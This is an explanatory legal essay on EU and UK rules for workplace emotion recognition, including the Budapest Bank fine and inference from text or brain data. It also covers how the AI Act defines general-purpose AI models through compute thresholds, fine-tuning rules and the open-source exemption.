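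These conditions make it difficult to relabel a monitoring product as a safety product, although an inspector would have to check both the software and how the employer uses the data. The Act also lets EU countries adopt laws that protect workers better, and the Commission suggests that such a law could forbid even medical uses at work.

### The scientific argument for the ban

Recital 44 refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition and names three shortcomings:

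- limited reliability: people who feel the same emotion don't always show it in the same way
- lack of specificity: one expression can go with several emotions, or with none
- limited generalisability: results from one culture or situation may not hold in another

Much emotion recognition technology is based on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that certain facial expressions reveal basic emotions shared by all humans. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga note that most systems still look for the usual six (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) or variations on them, although psychologists have disputed the theory since its early days.

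The best-known criticism is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review that the Commission's guidelines mention. It found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but far from consistently. Angry people scowled only about 30% of the time, and people also scowl when they are concentrating or have indigestion.

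Suppose, as a made-up example, that an employer has 1,000 workers, 100 of them are angry, and angry people scowl 30% of the time while everyone else scowls 5% of the time. A camera that flagged everyone scowling at a given moment would pick out 30 angry workers and 45 who weren't angry, and it would miss the other 70 angry workers.

Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) offer the strongest reply in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*. They used a neural network to label expressions in 6 million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to accompany the same kinds of event, such as weddings or fireworks, in every region. This finding weakens the objection about culture, but it is less useful to an employer because the study compared faces with events, not with what each person felt, and an average over millions of videos can be accurate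 even when individual guesses are poor.

Emotion recognition systems could become more accurate by combining the face with the voice and the situation. But a perfectly accurate system would still be illegal at work, because Recital 44 also bases the ban on the intrusiveness of these systems. The ban covers guesses about an employee's anger but not a customer's, although the guess about the customer is no more reliable. The reason for this limit must therefore be the imbalance of power that the recital describes.

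### Budapest Bank

The main European decision on emotion recognition predates the AI Act. On 8 February 2022, Hungary's data protection authority decided a case against Budapest Bank, which had used software to analyse recordings of its customer service calls. According to the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a summary supplied by the Hungarian authority, the software processed each day's calls overnight, searching for keywords and estimating each customer's emotional state.

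Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) lists the other things the software measured, including silences, interruptions, speed, volume and tone. The software then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied, and employees chose whom to call back. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days. It also used the software to assess its call-centre staff's performance.

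The bank argued that the system stored no identifiable data. The authority disagreed, because each recording had a unique number that the bank could link to a customer. Customers had no way to object and didn't know that software was judging their emotions. According to Lewis Silkin, the bank said telling them would have made the introduction to each call too long.

The bank didn't fully understand the system either. The precise method was the developer's trade secret, according to Chambers and Partners' *The Current Regulatory Framework for AI-driven Voice Analytics* (2022), a chapter by lawyers at CMS. The bank's impact assessment had found that the analysis posed a high risk, but it contained no real measures to reduce that risk.

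The authority fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000) and ordered it to stop analysing customers' emotions. The bank could continue other processing only if it complied with the GDPR. A court later upheld the decision, according to Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). CMS still lists the fine as Hungary's highest under the GDPR.

The authority also doubted that the software worked, because the software had found no recognisable emotion in 91.96% of cases. The CMS lawyers reply that it could still be useful if it found even a tenth of the angry customers who needed immediate help. They add that without automation a call centre can check only 1–2% of its calls.

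The 91.96% figure is weak evidence for either side. Most people who ring a bank may not feel strong emotions, and the figure doesn't show how often the software was right when it did report one. The authority made a better argument on proportionality, that needing fewer customer service staff didn't justify limiting people's fundamental rights. It also held that customers must be able to use the telephone service without the analysis, which suggests that customers, like employees, can have little choice.

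Lawyers disagree about how far the decision restricts other companies. The CMS lawyers think the authority objected to how the bank used the software and left room for a better-designed system. They think a company could still rely on its legitimate interests if it told customers in advance and let them refuse, although the authority hinted that only freely given consent would be enough. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* interprets the decision more strictly, as allowing companies to assess people's emotions only in rare situations, such as some kinds of patient treatment.

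Lewis Silkin reports that the authority also treated the ranking as automated decision-making, even though employees chose whom to call. The firm found this questionable, because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. The authority's summary doesn't list Article 22 among the provisions the bank had broken.

### Why the voice data was not treated as biometric

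The Hungarian authority never explicitly classed the voice data as biometric, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It applied the rules for ordinary personal data, with extra scrutiny because of the risks of AI.

The likely reason is the purpose test in Article 9 of the GDPR. Budapest Bank identified its callers from its records and used their voices only to judge their mood. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga conclude that emotion analysis of faces and voices generally falls outside Article 9 for this reason. *Emerging Biometric Modalities and their Use* (2022) describes a broader version of this gap, in which a company can identify people by username and then classify their bodily traits without triggering the rule on biometric data.

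Article 9 might still apply on another ground. The CMS lawyers think the decision suggests that some results of voice analysis, such as a caller's mental state, could be health data. They advise companies to record only that a caller was hard to understand, without noting a speech impediment as the cause. This small change to the records also improves the caller's privacy.

The case shows that people still have some protection where Article 9 has a gap, since the authority found breaches of the ordinary rules on lawfulness, transparency and the right to object. But those rules depend on weighing interests case by case, whereas Article 9 would have required the bank to meet a specific exception, usually explicit consent, before analysing any calls.

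The same issue would return if a court read the GDPR's definition of biometric data into the AI Act, because most emotion recognition systems would then fall outside the ban. Software that reduced an employee's voice to speed, volume and pitch would probably be legal, even if the employer knew from the login whose voice it was. A system that used the same face template to recognise each worker and infer their mood would still be banned. The employer would learn the same thing in both cases, which is a good reason to doubt that legislators intended this result.

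Under the Commission's reading of the AI Act, Budapest Bank's system would be high-risk when it scored customers and illegal when it inferred employees' emotions to measure their performance. Since August 2026, the bank would have had to tell callers about the scoring. The Hungarian authority had drawn a similar distinction, requiring a separate assessment for employees because of their subordinate position.

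### The UK's approach

The UK has no legal category for emotion recognition and no equivalent of the EU ban. The UK GDPR is the main law that applies to a British employer who wants to analyse employees' emotions.

In October 2022, the ICO warned organisations about systems that infer emotions from signals such as gaze, facial movements, gait and heartbeat. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, called the market immature and said the technology might never work. He said the ICO had not yet seen any emotion analysis that satisfied data protection law and would investigate organisations that put vulnerable people at risk. The warning added no new rules, but a company that ignored it would struggle to argue later that the risks were unknown.

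The ICO's 2024 guidance on biometrics is about recognising people, so it gives little help with a system that scores the mood of someone the employer has already identified. The ICO's wording after the Yoti case may be more relevant, because it says that learning about people from biometrics is "likely" to count as identification. An employer who scored staff moods might therefore need an Article 9 exception in the UK, even though Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga read the EU text more narrowly.

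Some systems may fall outside data protection law. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga describe a billboard at Piccadilly Circus in London that chose advertisements according to the age, gender and mood of people nearby. They argue that the GDPR wouldn't apply if nobody could identify those people. Passers-by might still object to an advertiser analysing their faces, even if it couldn't identify them.

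In *An eye on the future* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found that British rules on biometrics were fragmented and that most of the detailed guidance was aimed at police use of live facial recognition. Private companies and newer systems said to infer emotions or intentions received much less attention. The institute recommended a single law covering all of these, with stricter duties for riskier uses and an independent regulator to enforce them.

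Between December 2025 and February 2026 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, consulted on a legal framework for law enforcement's use of facial recognition and similar technologies. It asked whether the framework should also cover "inferential" technology, which analyses people's bodies and movements to infer their emotions or actions. Even the broadest version would apply only to law enforcement, so a call centre that scored its employees' voices would remain subject to existing general data protection rules.

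## The same inference from text, wearables or brain signals

An employer receives a score that rates a job applicant as emotionally unstable. Software might have produced it from the applicant's voice, interview transcript, typing rhythm, smartwatch heart-rate data or brain signals recorded by a headset. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) compares a score from brain signals with one from the applicant's writing and online posts. The two cases are otherwise identical, including the score's accuracy and the decision the employer uses it for. The employer could reject the applicant for the same reason in both cases, but different rules apply.

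### Five inputs under the AI Act

The EU ban on emotion recognition at work also protects job applicants, but the European Commission applies it only to inferences from biometric data. In its guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission says biometric data includes heartbeats, the way someone types and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. The Commission doesn't count written text as biometric data.

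| Source of the score | Biometric data? | Use on job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Yes | Banned |
| Transcript or online posts | No | Allowed, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Typing rhythm | Yes | Banned |
| Heart rate from a smartwatch | Yes | Banned |
| Brain signals (EEG) | Yes | Banned |

The table assumes that the software infers emotions. Emotional instability is arguably a lasting personality trait, whereas the Act's examples, such as anger and shame, are passing reactions. A vendor might therefore argue that a voice tool that predicts the trait directly does not infer an emotion. This argument would be risky, because the Commission wants "emotion" read broadly and has already rejected relabelling emotions as attitudes. It would fail if the tool first detected anger or anxiety and calculated the trait from that.

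When an applicant types an answer into a web form, the timing of the keystrokes is biometric data, but the finished words aren't. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission also lists click patterns as biometric, but not stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing habits such as sentence length. This is a little surprising, because a writing habit is a kind of behaviour, and stylometry can help reveal who wrote an anonymous letter. The Commission seems to separate what people's bodies do from what they write.

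Its examples of text analysis concern the style or tone of an article, so a regulator could argue that they don't cover judgements about the author. But the guidelines on prohibited practices also exclude, in general terms, any system that infers emotions without biometric data.

### Replacing a voice with its transcript

Switching to transcripts took the call-centre tool outside the emotion recognition rules, and it could also take an interview product outside the ban. The vendor could transcribe the applicant's words with speech recognition and pass only the text to a language model, which would still produce a stability score.

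The Commission's draft guidelines include a safeguard against splitting a high-risk system to avoid classification: the parts count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. A regulator might extend this rule and argue that the transcription and scoring software form one system that infers emotion from a voice. The argument looks weak for a plain transcript, because anyone could have spoken the same words. It is stronger if the transcript marks sighs, long pauses or a raised voice, since those come from how the applicant spoke. Some AI models also accept audio directly, so the vendor would have to make sure the model received only text.

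In January 2021, before the AI Act existed, the American video interview software company HireVue said it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. It said its analysis of their words had improved so much that the visual part added little. The change followed a privacy group's complaint to a US regulator and did not cover voices. It suggests that a vendor can replace bodily signals with words at little commercial cost, but it isn't evidence that vendors have done so to avoid the EU ban.

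Legislators could remove the incentive by extending the ban to text. The Commission must review the list of prohibited practices every year. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it concluded in May 2026 that changes would be premature, but it will monitor proposals to broaden the ban on emotion recognition.

### Rules that still cover the text version

The AI Act also treats most software that evaluates job applicants as high-risk, whatever data it uses. One of the European Commission's draft examples is a system that scores applicants' written or spoken answers and ranks the applicants to decide who gets an interview. Another checks applicants' backgrounds, including their social media history, and labels some of them "high risk". The classification stays the same even if a recruiter makes the final decision. Providers can exempt some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never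 one that profiles people, for example by scoring their personality.

The text version would therefore have to meet the high-risk requirements once they start to apply, but it wouldn't be banned. Similar software that applicants run on their own CVs to improve their chances wouldn't be high-risk under this heading, because the draft excludes tools that candidates control.

The GDPR already applies to all five versions. Each score is personal data, and producing it is profiling, which means evaluating someone's personal characteristics by automated processing. Applicants have a right to know about the profiling and to see their data. Article 22's limits on solely automated decisions also apply if the effects are legal or similarly significant, and an employer can't avoid those limits by adding a token human review. Under guidance that Horiuchi cites, the reviewer must consider the relevant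 data and have the authority and competence to change the result. Article 22 may also cover the vendor. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily.

Special protection under Article 9 of the GDPR depends on what the score reveals. A label such as "emotionally unstable" is close to a psychiatric diagnosis, so a regulator might treat it as health data, even if the software inferred it from an essay. The transcript could then be subject to rules as strict as those for brain signals. But a vendor could weaken the case for treating the score as health data by renaming it "resilience", and a court would have to decide how much the new name mattered.

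### Mood-tracking watches and chatbots

Outside work and education, emotion recognition from biometric data is high-risk but legal. The European Commission's draft classifies a smartwatch as high-risk if it uses heart rate or voice to tell its wearer that they seem sad or bored and suggests ways to feel better. This applies even if nobody else sees the results. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* predicted that this example would cause discussion in the wearables industry.

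The draft treats AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or emotional support, similarly. It doesn't specifically class them as high-risk if they work through language, but they may be high-risk if they infer emotions from voice or video calls. Someone who types "I can't stop crying" to a companion may therefore get less protection than someone whose voice sounds a little flat on a call.

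Regulating the smartwatch as an emotion recognition system looks like overreach if the danger is that powerful institutions judge people by their moods, since the wearer chose the feature and may be the only person to see the result. Regulating it is easier to defend if the dangers include bad advice to a vulnerable user or a company collecting a daily record of people's feelings. But a mood diary that analysed the user's typed entries could create these same dangers without counting as an emotion recognition system.

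### Laws on brain data

California's SB 1223, passed in 2024, adds neural data to the sensitive information protected by the state's consumer privacy law, which also covers job applicants. The law defines neural data as information obtained by measuring activity in the nervous system, and expressly excludes information inferred from non-neural sources. The headset's readings therefore count as neural data, but the transcript doesn't. The watch's heart rate data probably doesn't either, because the watch measures the pulse and not the nerves that help control it. Horiuchi points out that other privacy rules can still apply to the excluded inferences.

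It is less clear whether the finished score is neural data. A headset company could keep the readings and send the employer only a result such as "unstable". If the score didn't qualify, the employer could hold the most revealing part of the data but nothing that counts as sensitive under the amendment.

Colorado's HB 24-1058, also from 2024, classifies "biological data", including neural data, as sensitive. But data counts as biological only if it is used, or intended for use, to identify someone. An employer who already knows the applicant's name and uses a headset only to judge their stability could argue that the data falls outside the definition. The same gap keeps voice-based mood analysis outside Article 9's rule on biometric data. It is odd in a law about brain signals, where the main worry is what they reveal about someone's mind. The applicant would have a further problem, because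 Colorado's privacy act doesn't treat job applicants as consumers.

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that laws on the use of science and technology in people especially protect brain activity and information that comes from it. This gives brain data unusually high legal status, but the amendment doesn't specify what an employer should do with a score or mention inferences from text.

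UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, took a broader approach in its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, adopted in November 2025. It asks governments to apply its principles consistently to neural and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states, and to consider treating all such data as sensitive. It also addresses companies that require people to hand over this data to use a service, or that use it for targeted advertising without free and informed consent. The recommendation would cover every version of the stability score, but it isn't binding and doesn't specify who would have which duties to the applicant.

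### How much text reveals

The case for covering text depends partly on what software can learn from it. Peters and Matz tested this in a 2024 study that Horiuchi describes. They gave the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to 200 old Facebook posts per person and asked for estimates of the "Big Five" personality traits, one of which is neuroticism, roughly the opposite of emotional stability. The average correlation between these estimates and people's own questionnaire answers was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it ranged from 0.22 to 0.33 across the traits. Accuracy also varied with the number of posts and with people's age and gender.

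That is a real signal but a poor basis for rejecting anyone. Suppose an employer screened 1,000 applicants with a score that had this average correlation and turned away the 100 who seemed least stable. If the scores and the applicants' self-ratings both followed a bell curve, only about 21 of those 100 would also be among the 100 who had rated themselves least stable, compared with 10 if the employer had chosen at random.

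The result is now mainly of historical interest, because language models have improved greatly since GPT-4. Better models may infer more from the same posts, but only up to a point. People misjudge themselves, so even a perfect reading of someone's character wouldn't exactly match their questionnaire answers. Applicants also write to impress, and an answer drafted by a chatbot may reveal very little about the person who submitted it.

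Balliu and colleagues used data that smartphones collected in the background to predict how the severity of individual participants' depression would change. Neither study tested how an employer would use such predictions. But the scientific objections behind the ban seem to apply equally to weak guesses from text and from faces.

### A rule based on the inference

Horiuchi proposes that legal duties should start with the inference, whatever its source. The trigger has three conditions:

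- technology produces or substantially shapes a result, such as a score, label or alert
- someone presents or uses that result as evidence of how a person thinks, feels or intends to act, or of a similar mental characteristic
- the result is linked, or can reasonably be linked, to an identifiable person

The second condition is essentially a purpose test, regardless of how the vendor describes the product. A stability score labelled "engagement" or "risk" would still be covered if the employer used it to judge the applicant's mind. The inference doesn't have to be correct. A general ability to make such inferences isn't enough, so a language model wouldn't be covered merely because someone could ask it to analyse an applicant. A heart-rate reading wouldn't be covered either until software turned it into a claim about mood.

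Seven questions then determine how strict the rules are.

| Level | Main conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | No higher level applies | Mood app that keeps its results on the phone |
| Tier 2 | Invasive or closely worn device, continuous monitoring, or a vulnerable user | Continuing mood checks in voluntary health care |
| Tier 3 | Major decision, no real chance to refuse, or a serious error that is hard to reverse | Stability score used in hiring |
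| Banned unless a narrow exception applies | Secret or coerced inference about a core attribute, used for a major decision or manipulation; or a device that acts on someone without consent | Secret religious profiling to exclude applicants |

Horiuchi puts the employer's score in Tier 3 whether it comes from text or brain signals. The employer would have to validate the tool for that specific use, tell applicants how it uses the score and give a human reviewer the power to reject it. Where feasible, applicants could choose an equivalent process without the inference. Some of these duties guard against inaccurate scores, while others address the harm an accurate score can do by exposing a secret or helping an employer identify people it can pressure.

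The example might not belong in Tier 3. "Core attributes" include mental health and personality judgements that reveal a vulnerability, and emotional instability could easily be one. Hiring is a major decision, and if applicants who refused the test lost their chance at the job, the inference would also count as coerced. All the conditions for a ban would then be met. Two employers using the same software could get opposite answers, depending on how a regulator read "core" and whether the applicants had a real alternative.

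Adopting Horiuchi's proposal in the EU wouldn't remove the incentive to switch from audio to transcripts either. The proposal leaves stricter laws in place, so voice analysis would still be banned at work and text analysis would still be legal. The difference would shrink, because text analysis would carry more duties than it does now.

### Breadth, brain data and uses

Critics could object that the trigger covers too much. Horiuchi excludes unaided human judgements, recommendations based only on what people chose or did, and research results that nobody can link to an individual. But the definition includes claims about cognitive capacity, so it seems to cover an automatically marked reasoning test. Treating such a test like an emotion detector makes sense if the concern is unfair rejection. It makes much less sense if the concern is mental privacy, since people know what the test measures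 and choose their answers.

Horiuchi takes a different version of this objection more seriously. Once a law names a category of mental inference, institutions may start treating weak guesses as facts about people's minds. The proposed answer is that a score is never valid just because the law covers it. Employers would need a record of how the software produced the score, and they couldn't simply reuse a measure calibrated in a clinic for recruitment. This would help if regulators checked the records. Otherwise a vendor might advertise its compliance as evidence that the score worked.

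Defenders of separate rules for brain data argue that it is different in kind because people can choose their words but have little control over the signals a headset picks up, and because some devices can act on the brain as well as read it. Horiuchi accepts that these features justify extra duties, such as safe removal for an implant or an emergency stop for a device that stimulates the brain. Adding these duties seems a better response to the danger than excluding text altogether. Text is riskier in one way, because an employer can analyse years of an applicant's old posts without the applicant knowing, while it is hard to put a headset on someone secretly.

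Horiuchi considers regulating only harmful uses the most serious alternative. A legislator could ban employers from using software to judge applicants' emotional stability without defining mental data. Horiuchi agrees that such rules should take priority where they can describe the harm directly, but argues that they apply too late. A company might create a score, store it for years and sell it several times before anyone used it to make a decision. The GDPR already gives people some rights during that period, so the proposal would add most in places without a general data protection law.

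For the employer in the example, a rule based on how the software is used looks simpler. The AI Act's hiring category already applies to every type of input, and the text of the workplace ban doesn't mention biometric data. If legislators think employers shouldn't score applicants' emotions at all, they could state in the ban that it applies whatever data the software uses. They would then have to decide whether the ban should also cover a program that flags an angry email, which many employers would consider ordinary office software.

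## What counts as a general-purpose AI model in the EU

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models use a test based on what a model can do, because a test based on its intended purpose would fit badly. A language model that scores interview transcripts can usually also translate contracts, write advertisements and fix computer code, and its developer may never have thought about recruitment.

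Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition applies whether the developer sells access online or gives the model away. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. It doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range or how to count them, so translating between 50 languages could count as one task or many.

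Providers of these models must:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules
- give information about the model to companies that build on it
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content they used for training
- appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere

Providers of systemic risk models, the most capable class, have further duties.

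### From vague words to a number

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) turn the definition into a two-part test. A model should normally count as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), or images or video from text. The Commission calls this an "indicative criterion", so a model can meet it and still fall outside the definition, or fail it and still be covered.

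The Commission thought it couldn't draw up a precise list of tasks, and it wanted a test that developers could check easily. It built on Recital 98 of the Act, under which a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and its developer trained it on "a large amount of data". The recital doesn't define "a large amount". Training compute rises with both parameters and data, so a single compute threshold can cover both. According to the Commission, developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a billion-parameter model on a lot of data. It concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality. It singles out language because a model that can use language can communicate, store knowledge and reason.

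Three months earlier, in April 2025, the AI Office's working paper *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* had set the threshold ten times lower, at 10^22 FLOP. It presumed that a model trained with more compute than that was general-purpose if it could generate text or images. Both documents support their threshold with compute estimates for unnamed models of roughly a billion parameters. The working paper listed four, which had used between 3 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The final guidelines list eight, the lowest at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and omit the two smallest training runs from the April list. In a footnote, the Commission explains that the earlier low-compute examples were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research.

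That is a fair reason to leave them out of the calibration, because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. But the reason is unrelated to what the models can do. The same chatbot model, trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, was presumed to be a general-purpose model in April and probably didn't count as one in July.

### Estimating training compute

For most large language models, developers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

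C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the working paper counted only the active ones.

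| Parameters | Training tokens | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) | 8.4 × 10^22, below the line |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 7.2 × 10^23, above the line |

The two models are almost the same size, so nearly all of the difference in compute comes from the data. The smaller one would cross the Commission's threshold at about 2.4 trillion tokens. It has seven times the parameter count in Recital 98, and two trillion tokens is hard to describe as a small amount of data. A court that started from the recital might well find that this model is general-purpose even though it falls below the Commission's threshold. By contrast, one of the Commission's own reference models has only 600 million parameters but is above the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

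Developers can instead multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission gives the example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations a second and 50% utilisation, the result is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. At 45% utilisation, it would be just under 10^23. The guidelines accept any method the provider believes is accurate to within 30%, so a developer near the 10^23 threshold has some room to choose its estimate, though it should document its assumptions.

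### What goes into the count

The guidelines count compute differently for the two thresholds. For the 10^23 threshold, developers include only the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. For the much higher systemic risk threshold, they include nearly all the compute that improved the model's capabilities.

The difference matters most for synthetic data, training material that another model generated. Suppose a developer generates 100 answers to each question and trains on the best ten. The wider count includes the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible, while the narrower count doesn't seem to include any of it. In distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a "parent" model, neither count includes the compute used to train the parent.

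Merged models are harder to classify. A developer can average the parameters of two existing models of the same design without much further training. If each of them took 8 × 10^22 FLOP, the wider count for the merged model is 1.6 × 10^23, because the Commission explicitly adds the two together, though it wrote that rule for the systemic risk threshold. At the lower threshold for general-purpose models, the developer could argue that averaging isn't training and that its own model has used almost no compute. The AI Office could answer that every update to the original models also shaped the merged one. Merging models to stay under the threshold is only a possibility, and it wouldn't help if the merged model could plainly do a wide range of tasks.

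Providers can't avoid the rules by splitting up the training either, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its first large training run, or has others do on its behalf, as part of the same model.

### Models on the wrong side of the line

Most of the guidelines' examples are models that used 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, and still aren't general-purpose. A speech transcription model is the simplest. It generates text, so it passes both parts of the test, but if transcribing is all it can do competently, it doesn't meet the definition. The Commission reaches the same result for models that only:

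- read text aloud
- sharpen images or fill in missing parts of them
- compose songs from a text prompt
- produce sound effects, with some incoherent speech

Models for playing chess or predicting the weather fail the output test as well, so their developers don't need the exception.

The image-sharpening example doesn't quite fit the final test. The Commission says such a model meets the criterion because it can generate images, but the criterion now requires generating images from text, and a sharpening tool works from another image. The reasoning seems to come from the April version, in which any image generation was enough. The outcome is the same in both versions.

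The working paper said that a model trained only on code could fall outside the definition because coding was a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines drop this example and state that text includes code. The developer of a specialised coding model can still argue that it is narrow, but no longer has an official example to cite. The change seems sensible, since a model that writes good programs can do many things by running them.

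A developer can't use the exception just by describing a general model as a transcription tool. Under a capability test, classification depends on what the model can do, so limiting its advertising or interface doesn't change its classification. To qualify, the developer would have to train a model with narrow capabilities.

The guidelines also allow for the reverse case, in which a model below the threshold "exceptionally" performs a wide range of tasks and is therefore general-purpose. They don't give an example. The April paper's example was a speech model that matched text models on benchmarks, but speech is now part of the main test. Small distilled models are the most likely candidates, because they can learn a lot from a parent model whose training doesn't count toward the threshold.

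It is unclear how the AI Office would find a general-purpose model that falls below the compute threshold. Providers must notify the Commission of models with systemic risk, but not of other general-purpose models, so a developer below the threshold classifies its own model and may never be told if it is wrong. Benchmarks would test more directly than compute whether a model is general-purpose, but in April 2025 the AI Office thought they were too immature to support a reliable rule. The Commission has said only that it may take them into account in future.

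### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies fine-tune existing models, which means training them further on their own data. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, this can create a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the company becomes a provider. According to the Commission, it does so only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

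Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter model from the table above on 10 billion tokens of medical text. This takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) = 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP. The threshold is a third of the 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the original model, or 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The fine-tuning uses 1/500 of that, so the hospital group isn't a provider of the model.

If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, a fixed value applies, which is a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic risk model. The next table shows how much fine-tuning data would make someone the provider of the same 8-billion-parameter model.

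| Rule | Threshold | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Final rule, original compute known | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 5 trillion tokens |
| Final rule, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | About 700 billion tokens |
| April 2025 proposal | 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP | About 70 billion tokens |

A company that used a trillion tokens would thus be a provider if the original developer had kept its training figures secret, but not if it had published them. For any original model above the 10^23 threshold, the rule is stricter when those figures are unknown. Companies that plan heavy modifications therefore have a reason to prefer models with published training figures.

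The April proposal set one fixed compute threshold for modifying ordinary models of every size. The Commission switched to a relative threshold because processing the same amount of data takes more compute on a larger model, so modifiers of large models would have reached a fixed threshold with less data. A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the changes and the new training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold as a way to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without "excessive regulatory burden".

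The rule's weakness is that small modifications can have large effects. Someone can use a tiny fraction of the original compute to remove much of a model's safety training, so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The underlying standard mentions changes in systemic risk, so the AI Office could argue that this person is a provider. But a modifier who relied on the one-third figure would not expect that, and the Commission itself expects few modifications to qualify at present.

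### Models and the systems built on them

A model becomes an AI system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. If a vendor rents access to a language model and adds a dashboard to make a call-centre tool, the vendor is the provider of a system. The duties for general-purpose models stay with the company that developed the model. A developer that puts its own model into its own chatbot has the duties of both a model provider and a system provider.

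Developers can use this division to move the model duties to someone else. Suppose an American developer clearly and unequivocally forbids any use of its model in the EU, and a customer builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway. Under the guidelines, the customer counts as the model's provider. This prevents a model from reaching the EU market without a provider. But the customer may be unable to perform duties such as summarising training data that only the developer has seen.

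Keeping a model in-house doesn't always exempt it from the rules either. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model and used it to help decide on loans would probably be covered, even if customers never used the model directly.

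### The open-source exemption

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write the technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, because releasing a model's parameters reveals little about the data used to train it. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption.

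The first condition is that the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence fails this condition if it permits only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate agreement once a product has more than a certain number of users. Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models, for example, required a separate agreement for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Such a clause can disqualify a provider from the exemption even though it affects only a few very large companies.

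The model must also be free in practice. The Commission counts several arrangements as charging for it:

- free academic use but paid commercial use
- support contracts that users have to buy
- hosting the model only on a site that charges for access or shows paid advertising to its users
- collecting users' personal data in return for access, except strictly for security

Finally, the provider has to publish the parameters, the model's architecture and information about how to use it.

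The July text is less strict on open-source businesses than the April draft, which treated paid technical support as monetisation. Companies can now sell optional support or premium versions, as long as the basic model remains free and usable without them. The Commission also added that a licence may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. The Open Source Initiative's definition, which many programmers treat as the standard, requires that people can use the software for any purpose, so a model whose licence prohibits weapons development could count as open source under the AI Act but not under that definition.

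A provider can qualify for the exemption by deleting a clause from its licence, without changing the model. Unlike most ways of getting around a definition, this gives the public more of what the legislators wanted.

### Is the line in the right place?

Under the Commission's assumptions about speed and utilisation, 10^23 FLOP takes about 56,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $110,000, excluding staff, data and failed attempts. A start-up can afford this, and must then complete the same basic paperwork as a company many thousands of times its size. Small developers can reasonably complain about this, although the open-source exemption and the light duties for modifiers remove some of the burden.

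Authors and musicians might complain that the definition leaves out too many models. Whether a developer copied their work has little to do with how many tasks its model can perform. The maker of a narrow transcription model doesn't have to publish a summary of its training data, even if it trained the model on an enormous number of copyrighted recordings. The copyright duties in this part of the Act apply only to general-purpose models. That limit suits the documentation duties much better, since those exist to help companies that adapt one model to many uses.

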